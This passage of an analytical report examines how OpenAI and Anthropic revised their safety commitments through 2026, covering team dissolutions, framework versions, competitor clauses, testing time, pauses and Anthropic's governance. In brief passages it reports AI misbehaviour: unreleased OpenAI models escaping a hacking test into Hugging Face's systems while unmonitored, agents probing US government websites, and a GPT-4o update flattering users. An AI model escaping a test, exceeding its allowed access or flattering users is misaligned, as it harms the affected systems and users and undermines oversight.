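By most accounts, OpenAI did not keep the promise. *Fortune* reported in May 2024, citing about half a dozen unnamed people, that the team had never received anything near 20% and that managers had repeatedly turned down its requests for chips. Some of these people said it had never been clear how OpenAI would calculate the 20%. Leike said publicly that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power, but he gave no figure. OpenAI doesn't appear to have published any numbers that would settle the matter. The report is probably right in substance, since it is consistent with Leike's statement and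 OpenAI could easily have refuted it.

Sutskever and Leike resigned in mid-May 2024, ten months after the launch. Sutskever left on polite terms and said he was confident that OpenAI would build safe and beneficial AGI. Leike wrote that he had long disagreed with the company's leaders about its priorities, and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". He joined Anthropic later that month.

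OpenAI dissolved the team and moved its remaining members into other research groups, saying this would integrate their work more deeply with the rest of its research. Altman agreed with Leike that OpenAI had a lot more to do, and said the company was committed to doing it.

The same week, *Vox* revealed that departing employees risked losing shares they had already earned if they refused to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. Altman said he was embarrassed and had not known about the term, and OpenAI released former staff from it. Safety researchers who left quietly before then may have been content or may have had a large sum at stake, so we can infer very little from their silence.

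### Later safety teams

OpenAI has had several other teams with responsibility for safety or for the mission, and most of them have not lasted.

| Team | Task | Leaders | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superalignment | Control of AI smarter than people | Sutskever and Leike | OpenAI dissolved it in May 2024 |
| AGI Readiness | Advice on whether OpenAI and the world were ready for AGI | Miles Brundage | OpenAI disbanded it in October 2024, when Brundage left |
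| Mission Alignment | Explaining and promoting the mission | Josh Achiam | OpenAI disbanded it in February 2026 and gave Achiam a new role |
| Preparedness | Tests for catastrophic risks | Aleksander Madry, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, then Dylan Scandinaro | The *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI disbanded it in July 2026, which OpenAI denies |

The Preparedness team matters most for releases because its tests determine which safeguards a model needs. OpenAI moved Madry, the team's head, to other research in July 2024, less than a year after he took charge. Quiñonero Candela left the post in 2025, and OpenAI hired Scandinaro from Anthropic to fill it in February 2026.

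Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, left in July 2026 after two years in the job. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*, reports that all the safety teams then came under Mia Glaese, whose title became vice president of research and safety. Saachi Jain replaced Heidecke, at first as interim head.

A few weeks later, OpenAI reportedly disbanded its Preparedness team. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, the company gave biological risk, cybersecurity and other subjects to senior people in existing teams. A spokesperson agreed that the work was divided this way but insisted that the team still existed and that its research leaders all reported to Jain. Constantin worried that no single team now sees the whole picture.

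Placing safety staff within research can make sense, because people who work beside those training a model can notice problems early and a separate team is easy to ignore. But the executive who must deliver better models then also settles disputes with the safety staff who might delay them.

It is hard to say how much drift the turnover indicates, because senior people often leave AI companies and most of OpenAI's founders have gone too. But it does show that a promise made to or through one team may lapse when the team or its leaders go. After OpenAI dissolved Superalignment, nobody had the job of asking for the rest of the promised 20% of compute.

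### The Preparedness Framework

OpenAI published the first version of its safety framework in December 2023. Under the framework, OpenAI scored each model as low, medium, high or critical in four categories: cybersecurity, persuasion, autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI would release a model only if it scored medium or lower once safeguards were in place, and would develop it further only if it scored high or lower.

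The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three categories: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Before release, a model with High capability needs safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm. A model at the second level, Critical, also needs them during development, and OpenAI promised to halt work on such a model until it had specified sufficient safeguards.

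Fortune (2025) contrasted this with OpenAI's earlier promise not to release anything above medium risk. The difference is smaller than it sounds because the old limit applied to the risk score after safeguards. OpenAI could already have released a very capable model if it judged that its safeguards brought the risk down to medium. In both versions, the decision depends on whether OpenAI thinks its own safeguards are sufficient.

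Dropping persuasion was a more substantial change. OpenAI said it would handle persuasion through monitoring and its terms of service, for instance by restricting the use of its models in political campaigns. It argued that persuasion did not fit its definition of severe harm. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, found this unconvincing. He pointed to the first version's Critical threshold, which described a model able to talk almost anyone into acting on a belief against their interests. Terms of service seem a weak defence against such a model.

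Legislation has since brought back part of the subject. In May 2026 OpenAI published a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to explain how it meets new legal requirements in California and the European Union (OpenAI, 2026). The document covers harmful manipulation and loss of control. OpenAI says the Preparedness Framework is still the foundation of its approach.

*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 version, welcomed its attention to the danger that a misaligned model might do harm while OpenAI was using it internally, which the first version had barely mentioned. But it objected that the new text didn't state how confident OpenAI must be that its safeguards work, and so "isn't much of a commitment". Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, noticed that the company had also narrowed a requirement to test specially trained versions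 of its models and had left this out of its list of changes.

The two versions assign decisions in much the same way. A Safety Advisory Group of employees assesses the risks and makes a recommendation. Altman, or someone he designates, decides whether to accept it, and the board's safety committee can overrule him. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) recommended removing the leadership's power to override the advisory group. Under the current rules, the executive with most responsibility for the company's commercial success makes the first binding decision, which stands unless the committee overrules it.

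### The competitor clause

The 2025 version also added a clause that lets OpenAI lower its safeguards if another developer releases a model with High or Critical capability without comparable protection. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened. It must also judge that the change wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, announce the change publicly, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

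Fortune described the clause as allowing OpenAI to consider releasing even a critical-risk model if a rival had already released a similar one. This fairly describes the most worrying case but omits the conditions.

The reasoning behind the clause is that one company's restraint protects hardly anybody once a dangerous capability is freely available. This is often true. If criminals can already get help with cyberattacks from one unprotected model, a second may give them little new help. But the clause then lets OpenAI lower its safeguards almost to the level of its least careful competitor. Several companies can also use the same reasoning in turn. If five each add a tenth of the original risk, and each considers its own addition too small to matter, the total risk rises by half.

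The clause also fits badly with the argument for entry, because it makes other developers' carelessness a reason for OpenAI to be less careful. The duty to announce any change is a real protection, since it would let outsiders object. OpenAI doesn't appear to have announced any use of the clause. Anthropic had a similar clause before OpenAI, so OpenAI was following an established practice.

The April 2025 version still seems to be in force. OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting the rules, but it does not appear to have published a replacement, and in November Stokel-Walker still described the 2025 version as current.

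### Testing time and disputed releases

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and spent more than six months testing and adjusting it before release. By 2025, outside testers had far less time. When the reasoning model o3 came out in April 2025, METR, one of these testers, wrote that it had evaluated the model in a relatively short time and with limited access to information. OpenAI also became less strict about publishing safety reports before release. In February 2025 it released its research agent Deep Research about three weeks before the full safety report, and in April it released GPT-4.1 without one, saying the model was not at the frontier.

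Anonymous accounts describe a sharper decline. In July 2024 the *Washington Post* reported that OpenAI had compressed GPT-4o's safety tests into one week to meet a launch date, and that managers had planned the launch party before knowing the results. OpenAI conceded that the launch had been stressful for its teams but denied cutting corners. In April 2025 the *Financial Times*, citing eight people, reported that staff and outside groups now had days for tests that had once taken months. OpenAI said automation had made its testing faster.

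That answer may be partly right. Automated tests save time, and a company that releases a new model every few weeks is often testing small changes to a model it already understands. But some problems take time to find, however fast the tests run. One person who had tested GPT-4 told the *Financial Times* that some of its dangerous capabilities were discovered only two months into testing.

The best-documented case of OpenAI releasing a model against advice comes from the company's own account. In April 2025 it updated GPT-4o, making the model so flattering that it endorsed users' bad ideas, and withdrew the update within days. OpenAI wrote that some expert testers had felt something was slightly off, but that it went ahead because the measurements looked good and users in a trial liked the new version. It called this the wrong decision. The testers' warning was vague, and the case didn't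 involve a catastrophic risk. Still, one would expect commercial pressure to have this effect, with evidence of popularity outweighing specialists' doubts.

David Robinson, who wrote the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, resigned in the autumn of 2026 and publicly criticised the company. The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026) summarises his essay in *The Atlantic*, which argued that the rush from launch to launch leaves too little room for care. He blamed the company's culture rather than any missing rule. OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices. One departing employee's opinion doesn't prove that standards fell, but few people were better placed to see how the tests were fitted around the launches.

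The mid-2026 index, by contrast, gave OpenAI a narrow lead over its rivals in risk assessment for its broader set of tests and varied work with outside testers. So OpenAI may well test for more dangers than it did in 2023 while giving its testers less time with each model. But the index stopped collecting evidence on 3 June, shortly before the most serious failure of OpenAI's safeguards so far.

### The pauses of 2026

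In July 2026 some of OpenAI's unreleased models broke out of a test of their hacking abilities and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Nobody had told them to attack it, according to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*. OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards for the test. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI had not been running its monitoring on the model that escaped, because it had underestimated what the model could do. This exposed a general weakness of if-then commitments, since a developer that is late to notice a capability will also be late to apply the safeguards for it.

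On 7 August OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra, a different model it was developing, had Critical capability in cybersecurity. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company, citing the framework, expanded its testing, slowed Astra's development and paused internal work that didn't meet stricter security rules.

Eleven days later OpenAI disclosed that it had paused one type of training for about two weeks and put its largest training run on hold. It had also made a new form of monitoring mandatory for its most capable models in that type of training. The monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power needed. That is a lot for a company short of chips to use on a precaution, and it is much better evidence of care than another statement of principles.

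On 1 September, OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* that Astra did meet the Critical threshold, the first of its models to do so, and described the stronger safeguards for its release. The framework had therefore made a difference when it became burdensome to follow. But only 25 days had passed since the first warning, and OpenAI had decided for itself what counted as an adequate safeguard at this level. Outsiders can't easily tell whether the company solved the problem quickly or set a standard that it could meet quickly.

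The timing of the rewrite raises the same doubt. OpenAI announced it just as the old rules began to hold back an important model, but also just after learning that a model can do damage before anyone considers releasing it. The new framework's mandatory monitoring is stricter than what it replaced, but whether the rest is stricter will depend largely on what happens to the promise to halt development and the competitor clause.

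In late September OpenAI stopped training its latest models again, hours after it disclosed that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on US government websites. It promised to resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*), and it expected to need further pauses. Both pauses followed incidents, and OpenAI alone judged when it was safe to continue.

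In November OpenAI began letting outsiders check some of those judgments. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes how METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce examine its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring from a secure site within the company. The protocols cover discussions with employees, conflicts of interest, disputes and the publication of results.

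## Anthropic's promises about the frontier and about pausing

Anthropic's founders left OpenAI and started their own company in 2021, saying they wanted to put safety first. Many supporters came to believe that the company would not push forward the frontier of AI capability, and that it would pause if its safeguards fell behind its models. The first belief rests mostly on private conversations. Anthropic printed the promise to pause in bold type in a public policy and withdrew it in February 2026.

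### The belief about the frontier

Anthropic's published statements about the frontier described cautious past or usual conduct, but did not commit the company to hold back if it one day had the best model in the world. In *Core Views on AI Safety*, it wrote that it generally did not publish research on making models more capable, because it did not want to speed up progress. It also wrote that it had kept its first Claude model for safety research in 2022 and began releasing it once the gap between it and the best public models had narrowed.

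Some outsiders remember hearing something firmer. Ruben Bloom and Oliver Habryka have helped run an online forum where much of the debate about AI risk takes place. Bloom recalls that in 2022 Anthropic employees justified their work to him by saying the company "commits to not push the frontier". Habryka also thought there had been a promise, and when he complained that Anthropic had broken it, many employees disputed this. Mowshowitz collects these recollections in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) and adds his own. He writes that people made major life decisions based on this belief, and that he saw no sign of anyone at Anthropic correcting it.

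In March 2024, Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus and advertised it as better than its rivals on most common benchmarks. By spring 2026, Mowshowitz thought Claude Opus 4.6 and the coding agent Claude Code were very clearly the frontier.

Whether this broke a promise depends on wording that outsiders can't check. "Pushing the frontier" could mean training a better model than anyone else has, releasing one, or speeding up the whole field. A company that built the best model and kept it for safety research would be pushing the frontier only in the first sense. Amodei seems to have cared about the distinction between training and releasing before he founded Anthropic. The journalist Karen Hao reports that at OpenAI he argued for enlarging the company's language model as fast as possible but not releasing it immediately.

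The belief also fitted badly with Anthropic's case for existing, which requires a careful developer to be at or near the frontier. A company could in theory stay just behind its rivals for years, but it would need investors and customers who were content with second best, and it would have to judge its rivals' unreleased models accurately enough not to overtake them by accident.

The most useful testimony comes from Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee, who agreed in a public exchange that talk of not pushing the frontier had helped recruit people worried about safety more than the pause policy had. He said he regretted whatever part he had played in this. Habryka grants that the evidence of a promise is largely private and therefore ambiguous to others. The critics also know one another well, so their memories are not fully independent.

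Anthropic staff very probably did say such things, and the company gained from it. It is much less clear whether anyone with the authority to bind the company promised anything. People may therefore have misunderstood Anthropic's position from the start, which would explain this case at least as well as drift does. Anthropic would share the blame for that misunderstanding, since it had good reason to notice it.

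### The scaling policy of 2023

The evidence about pausing is much better, because Anthropic (2023) published the promise. Its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023 was the first safety framework from any frontier developer. It defined a series of AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely modelled on the biosafety levels American laboratories use for dangerous germs. Anthropic put Claude 2, its model then, at ASL-2, which meant the model showed early signs of dangerous abilities but posed no significant risk of catastrophe.

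A model would reach ASL-3 if it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse, or if it showed early signs of being able to copy itself and keep running without human help. Before training such a model further, Anthropic had to make the model's weights hard for criminals to steal. It could release the model only if world-class experts had tried and failed to get dangerous help from it.

Because developers can't measure a model's abilities continuously during training, the policy included a safety margin. Anthropic would test after every fourfold increase in effective compute, which is roughly the computing power a model would have needed if training methods had not improved. It aimed for the tests to give a warning at a sixth of the effective compute level that worried it. If the danger began at 600 units, for example, the tests should give a warning from 100 units. A model that just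 avoided a warning at 99 would be tested again by 396, well short of 600.

If a test triggered a warning before the safeguards were ready, Anthropic would stop training and investigate. If the test proved too cautious, the company could design a better one, amend the policy and continue. Otherwise it could not resume training until it had defined the next level and put the required security in place. If the model had already passed that level, Anthropic would lock down the weights and consider deleting them.

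Anthropic summed this up as a commitment to "pause the scaling" or delay new models whenever its ability to build them exceeded its ability to follow the safety procedures. It promised to manage its finances so that it could afford such a pause. It also promised to define the tests for ASL-4 before training any ASL-3 model, so that the next limit would always be set in advance.

According to a footnote in the first version, a catastrophic risk from other companies' models would not make the same risk acceptable in Anthropic's. The only exception was an "extreme emergency" that AI would help to defend against, such as a rogue state scaling up AI so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent. Anthropic could then loosen its rules substantially, but in consultation with governments and with as much public explanation as possible.

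Anthropic encouraged people to take the promise seriously. Its *Responsible Capability Scaling*, written in response to the British government, described the company as "unilaterally adopting" the policy and called the pause commitment perhaps the policy's most notable aspect. Anthropic reserved the right to change the policy with its board's approval, after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, but it expected most changes to be incremental, such as adding a new level or adjusting a test.

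### From emergencies to ordinary rivals

The second version followed in October 2024. Anthropic's *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) presented it as more flexible, but said the company still would not train or deploy models without adequate safeguards.

Much of this revision looks like learning from experience. Anthropic extended the interval between tests from three months to six because it had found that the shorter one left its teams too little time to improve the tests. It dropped the sixfold margin because nobody yet knew how to measure one reliably. It also added a threshold for models that could greatly speed up AI research, a danger the first version had no test for. Anthropic's log of policy changes (Anthropic, 2026) still lists the shortfalls it admitted at the time. One round of tests had finished three days late, and some tests had left out basic techniques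 for drawing out a model's full abilities.

The competitor clause changed much more. Under the second version, Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's capability thresholds without equivalent protection and so posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic reasoned, as OpenAI did in its later clause, that its own model would then add little to the danger. If it lowered its safeguards, Anthropic would have to acknowledge the overall risk, including from its own systems, and press the US government to regulate.

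An ordinary competitor could now trigger an exception that had previously required an actor such as a rogue state. The clause also reversed the principle in the 2023 footnote, since other companies' dangerous models could now make Anthropic's own dangerous models acceptable.

Two smaller revisions followed in 2025. In March, Anthropic added a threshold for models that could help state weapons programmes, but dropped its promise to define each new level before reaching the one below it. In May, it narrowed the ASL-3 security standard, which no longer had to protect against sophisticated insiders. The standard had previously made an explicit exception only for highly sophisticated insiders working for a state.

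Anthropic made the May change eight days before it released its first model under ASL-3. Its explanation was reasonable, since an amateur who wants help with a biological weapon is more likely to trick a public model than to get an employee to steal one. But outsiders can't be sure this was the reason, because Anthropic relaxed the standard just before it had to meet it.

### What version 3.0 changed

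On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced the whole policy. The new *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company plans to do regardless of what its rivals do from what it thinks every frontier developer should do. The table gives shortened versions of both lists.

| What a model can do | What Anthropic plans regardless of rivals | What it recommends for the whole industry |
|---|---|---|
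| Help people with basic scientific training make chemical or biological weapons | Keep its ASL-3 safeguards or improve on them | A strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
| Help expert teams make weapons far deadlier than past catastrophes | Extend safeguards of ASL-3 strength to more uses and advise policymakers on early detection | The same argument for well-funded attackers, probably with security that can resist states |
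| Sabotage important work, such as the training of later models | Report on the model's abilities, its behaviour and the monitoring of it | A strong argument that the model will not commit sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely |
| Automate or dramatically speed up AI research | Pursue ambitious security projects, log all critical development work, test alignment and get outside review | A strong argument that states, insiders and the models themselves will not cause a catastrophe |

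Anthropic says it can't commit on its own to the recommendations in the right-hand column. The biggest practical difference is that protection against theft by states, roughly the fourth of the think tank RAND's five security levels, is now only an industry recommendation.

The company also introduced two new kinds of document. One, the Frontier Safety Roadmap, sets out public goals for security, alignment, safeguards and policy. Anthropic describes these goals as ambitious but achievable and grades its own progress. They are not "hard commitments", though Anthropic says it will try not to lower a goal merely because it failed to reach it.

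Anthropic must produce a Risk Report every three to six months that assesses the total danger from its models and explains why the company considers the benefits worth the risk. The report also covers models that Anthropic uses only internally if they pose significant extra risks. If the case for going ahead depends heavily on rivals being just as dangerous, the board and the trust must both approve the report. Otherwise, the chief executive and the official responsible for the policy decide. Outside review is required only when a model can dramatically speed up AI research and the public version of the report leaves out important information.

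Anthropic still promises to delay in two narrow cases. If it has such a model and clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon, it will delay until it can make a strong case for safety or no longer has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that all its relevant competitors can make a strong case for safety, it will delay until it matches them. It also promises to try to adopt any better safeguard that a competitor shows to be practical, but not necessarily to delay for it.

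These promises don't apply in the situation that the argument for entry was mainly about. Suppose Anthropic has a model that can automate AI research, and a careless rival is three months behind. Anthropic then has no clear lead, and its rival has no strong case for safety, so neither promise to delay applies. Anthropic may still choose to wait, but the policy doesn't require it.

In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, written for the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic has reversed its default for future safeguards. The default used to be strong safeguards, which Anthropic could weaken if rivals had weaker ones. The default is now weaker safeguards, and Anthropic will adopt the stronger ones only if other developers do or if it has a clear lead.

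This matters most when Anthropic doesn't know what its rivals are doing. The old policy would have required it to keep the strong safeguard in that case, but the new one does not. Anthropic admits that it often won't have enough information to tell which situation it is in.

### The revisions since February

Anthropic revised the policy four more times by July 2026. In April, it stated in version 3.1 that it remained free to pause even when the policy didn't require it, and "would strongly consider" doing so. Anthropic already had that freedom, and this statement was much weaker than a promise to pause. Version 3.2, later that month, tightened the policy by allowing the Long-Term Benefit Trust to demand outside review of a Risk Report, requiring the trust's approval of the reviewers, and guaranteeing it regular briefings. Version 3.3, in May, redefined the threshold for the most dangerous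 biological and chemical weapons.

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July and reduced an internal check. Anthropic previously had to share its full Risk Reports with all staff who had regular clearance. It now has to share them with only 200 or more people, while the rest get a lightly edited version. Anthropic said it made the change because the company was growing and some of the information was highly sensitive.

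Version 3.4 also changed the definition of automated AI research, for the second time since February. A model now qualifies if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times their cost. The threshold is also met if AI progress doubles in speed and automation is the probable cause. But Anthropic will not count it as met if AI tools only prevent a slowdown, however much work the tools are doing. The company says it always meant the start of runaway self-improvement. Still, the definition determines when outside review becomes compulsory and when the promise to use a lead for safety applies, so a narrower definition postpones both.

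### Karnofsky's defence

Holden Karnofsky helped METR develop the idea of these policies in 2023, joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 and led the work on version 3.0. He takes significant responsibility for the change and thinks it should have come sooner.

His most original argument is that the old rules made honest risk assessment harder. If Anthropic had declared a model past one of the higher thresholds, it would have had to stop or slow down drastically, which would have badly hurt the company. He felt great pressure to conclude that models were not yet that capable, or that safeguards were nearly good enough. He doesn't think the company made any unreasonable judgments as a result, but he wanted to remove the pressure before that happened.

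This is believable partly because it doesn't make his employer look good. Anthropic's own records also show the problem developing. On 10 February 2026, two weeks before the rewrite, the company announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the threshold for automating the work of a junior researcher. It added that ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective judgments than it would like. The old policy would have required Anthropic, if a model crossed that threshold, to show how it had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing its own goals. Version 3.0 removed the threshold and kept only the higher one.

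However, the pressure that Karnofsky describes could also be a reason to have an outside body judge whether a model had crossed the line, while keeping the consequences the same. Karnofsky answers that few organisations have both the expertise and the necessary independence from Anthropic, and that an unfair reviewer could do great damage because the company couldn't discuss secret details in its defence. This is a fair reason to test outside review first, as the company was doing, but a weaker reason to remove the consequences before the tests were finished.

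Karnofsky also argues that a lone pause would do little good. He expects that some companies close behind the frontier would treat it as an opportunity, and that Anthropic would look alarmist in the present political climate. Anthropic (2026), in its announcement of the rewrite, calls the difficulty a "zone of ambiguity". Its models pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low. But these tests don't show that the risk is high either, and more powerful models are available by the time a long laboratory study is finished. A company that paused in this situation would have little evidence to convince others to do the same.

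Williams and Freund, by contrast, think a pause would have been a credible sign that Anthropic took the danger seriously, and might have led others to act. Neither view has had a real test. OpenAI's interruptions later in 2026 each followed a particular problem, and we can infer little from a halt of a few weeks about one that might last years.

Meeting the higher levels might well have taken years. Karnofsky thought the old policy implied protecting the weights against state-backed thieves, perhaps within two years, and he saw no plausible way to do this without a long pause or something close to one. RAND wrote that its highest level of security was not currently possible and would probably require help from national security agencies. Anthropic had not yet defined its own higher levels and could have made them easy to meet, but it said that this would have undermined the spirit of the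 policy.

Karnofsky's last main point is that Anthropic could always revise the policy. METR's original proposal included an exception in case others raced ahead, and he says a long voluntary pause was never one of his main goals. He wanted such policies to make companies work harder on safeguards and to give lawmakers something to copy. By that measure, the first version had some success. He thinks that without it, Anthropic would not have made its models so resistant to misuse for biological weapons.

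He now believes that an achievable goal motivates people better than an impossible one, just as a runner does better by trying to beat a personal record than a world record. But he also accepts that Anthropic is responsible for giving people the impression that it was restricting its own future choices.

### The case that Anthropic broke a promise

Habryka and Mowshowitz argue that Anthropic should lose some trust because it made a promise, benefited from it and then broke it. They don't ask the company to follow a bad rule. Habryka calls the old policy obviously unworkable and thinks Anthropic was right to abandon it. Mowshowitz thanks the company for admitting the change in advance instead of quietly ignoring its policy later.

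Habryka says that Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound them to the mast, like Odysseus sailing past the Sirens. Some told him they were ready to pause if they could not protect their models from state-backed hackers.

In one public example, a critic complained that the policy did not make clear when Anthropic would pause. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at the company, answered that the conditions were "very clear" and that the critic could not have read the policy. Hubinger has since said that he was describing what the policy required at the time, not promising that it would never change. Thomas also thinks that critics have taken this particular comment out of context.

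Thomas largely agrees with the critics on the general point, though. He wrote that much of the first version, and many employees' statements in 2023 and 2024, presented a far more "ironclad" commitment than the new policy reflects. He called this poor judgment and included himself in the criticism, but exempted Karnofsky, who he said had been consistent from the start. He still thinks version 3.0 is an improvement.

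Before the change, Anthropic's policy required the company to stop in certain circumstances. The revised policy dropped that requirement for most of them, so it is hard to accept the view of Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, who told *Time* that he didn't think the company was making a U-turn.

The earlier competitor clause doesn't fully answer the critics either. Under the second version, a rival had to cross a threshold first, or be about to, before Anthropic could weaken its safeguards. Mowshowitz observes that Anthropic can now be the first to cross one. By its own account, Anthropic also gave up the rule without having needed the exception. When it explained the change, it wrote that the situation it feared, in which it paused while careless rivals moved ahead, "has not yet arisen".

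Karnofsky considered keeping the old policy until Anthropic needed the exception, and he doesn't think that would have been clearly wrong. He rejected it because staff would have had to follow two incompatible plans, and because other companies would have learned from a last-minute change that they could drop a promise as soon as it became inconvenient. But some of them may learn this from the earlier change too.

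The timing raises another problem of trust. Karnofsky began pushing for the new approach in February 2025, and Thomas recalls that staff could read early discussions of something similar a month earlier. For another year, Anthropic's public policy still promised a pause. Companies don't normally publish every internal debate, and Mowshowitz reports that the board approved the change only very recently. Still, people who took jobs at Anthropic during that year, or defended the company, were relying on a promise that the official in charge of revising the policy already wanted to remove.

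### The mixed verdict from GovAI

Williams and Freund disliked the new policy at first but came to view it more favourably. They had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause, and the old exception had already made the promise conditional. In their view, Anthropic had three choices: keep the promise and fall behind, keep it and use the exception when necessary, or drop it openly and offer something else. They think the second would have tempted the company to exaggerate how little its own models added to the danger, and they prefer the third.

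They give Anthropic credit for leaving its existing safeguards in place and for reporting on internal models, which can be dangerous before release. But they think the change makes Anthropic more likely to release a model whose risks are unacceptable, because a report of high risk will attract much less attention than a broken promise to pause. They also worry that other companies will weaken their own policies without adding any of the new reporting.

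Their most practical criticism is that Anthropic could have promised more on its own. It could have guaranteed a minimum staff or budget for its safety goals, or required the board to approve the release of any model above a certain capability. Neither measure would have depended on what rivals did, and neither would have been much of a burden. They add that a company that blames a collective problem should campaign harder for the regulation that would solve it. If competition were the only reason Anthropic loosened the policy, one would expect more such measures alongside it.

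### Learning, drift or a mistaken impression

Anthropic can credibly say it learned that capability thresholds were blurry, that frequent tests could crowd out better ones, and that a fixed list of safeguards quickly goes out of date. These lessons justify more flexible tests and fuller explanations of how the company reaches its judgments, but they don't by themselves justify removing the duty to stop when it can't show that a model is safe.

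The new policy cites competition as the reason for that step, but the 2023 version had already ruled out careless competitors as an excuse. The slow progress of regulation is more likely to have been new information. Sam Bowman, another Anthropic researcher, says the company misjudged how favourable the political environment would be by now. Karnofsky, however, says this was not new and was not his main reason. In 2023 he had also doubted that any company could protect its weights against states if powerful AI arrived soon. People inside Anthropic evidently learned different things at different times, and some had never expected the strictest parts of the policy to work.

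The replacement covers some risks better than the old rule did. Anthropic now reports systematically on its internal models and on possible sabotage by them, and the trust can ask for an outside opinion. But the company can go ahead even after a report finds a high risk. Across its revisions, Anthropic has both tightened and loosened its rules on testing and oversight, but every substantive change to the duty to stop, up to version 3.0, weakened it. Anthropic widened the exception from a global emergency to an ordinary rival, then dropped the general rule.

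A mistaken first impression can explain only part of this. Outsiders were careless to ignore the company's right to amend its policy, but they read the pause promise much as many employees did, and Anthropic had highlighted it to a government. Board papers or messages from 2023 would be needed to show that its leaders never meant the promise. If the company did arrange its finances so that it could afford a pause, its financial records would be good evidence that it had been serious. Anthropic doesn't appear to have published either kind of record.

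Anthropic's written commitment has clearly drifted, and competitive pressure explains the change to its pause promise better than learning does. How far its practice has also drifted is still uncertain. Critics can't name a model that Anthropic released and that the old policy would clearly have stopped, and Williams and Freund found no current safeguard that the company had lowered. But there is also no proof from its defenders that Anthropic would ever have kept the promise if that had required a large sacrifice.

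Critics cited the dropped promise again in November 2026, in a public statement against the company. Mowshowitz has said he will publicly admit he was wrong if Anthropic ever pauses for an extended period and gives up something important by doing so. Also in November, the company delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, though no rule required it to.

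## Anthropic's trust, its share listing and its costly refusals

In most cases, no rule now requires Anthropic to stop, so its restraint depends on the people who control it. That control changed in November 2026, when the company sold shares to the public and guaranteed its founders a majority of the ordinary shareholder vote.

### Who elects whom

The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects and removes four of Anthropic's seven directors. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for the share sale, describes the trustees as financially disinterested. One of the trust's five seats was empty when Lichtenberg (2026) reviewed the filing in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*. The chair, Neil Shah, runs a global health charity. The other trustees are Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank, the former Federal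 Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke and the Harvard physicist Christopher Stubbs. None of them made a career in AI safety, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks the trust looks like a body for good governance rather than for AI safety.

The company now has five classes of stock, and only Class A was for sale.

| Class | Main holders | Votes |
|---|---|---|
| A | The public and the founders, among others | One per share, but never more than 49.9% of the general vote in total |
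| N | Business partners, including Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires them |
| T | The trust, which has the only share | Elects four of the seven directors |
| F | A company owned by the seven founders, which has the only share | 50.1% of the general vote, including the election of the other three directors |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters only |

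The founders' votes don't depend on how much of the company they own. Each founder has about 240 million Class A shares, so together they own roughly 9% of the company. If they keep their pledge to give away 80% of that, they will own about 2% and still have 50.1% of the votes. When The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* revealed the plan in August, Anthropic's leaders had never had extra votes.

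The founders lose their majority once their joint company has had fewer than three of them in it for 90 days. The public would then in effect choose three directors, and the trust would still choose four. If the founders are still there but no majority of them agrees, their votes are split in the same proportions as the public's, so outside investors would decide the matter.

The trust has no end date, but Anthropic said in 2023 that large enough supermajorities of stockholders could change it without the trustees' consent. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a pseudonymous forum post, finds no such override in the company's certificate of incorporation and concludes that it must be in the trust agreement, which Anthropic had not published by 7 October. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the trust. Stokel-Walker says any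 change to the structure would be very difficult because several parties must agree. Both can be right, since the trust would be very hard for outsiders to change but perhaps not for the founders if their staff agreed with them.

Public shareholders can vote, but Anthropic warns them that they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome". They can also sell or sue. Delaware law lets anyone with $2 million of a listed PBC's shares, about 24,000 shares at Anthropic's offer price, sue over how the directors balance profit and purpose. Before the listing, an investor needed 2% of the company to do this. Investors can bring such a case whether they think Anthropic is too careless or too cautious, but they would probably lose either way because the law gives directors so much discretion.

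### When investors object to a delay

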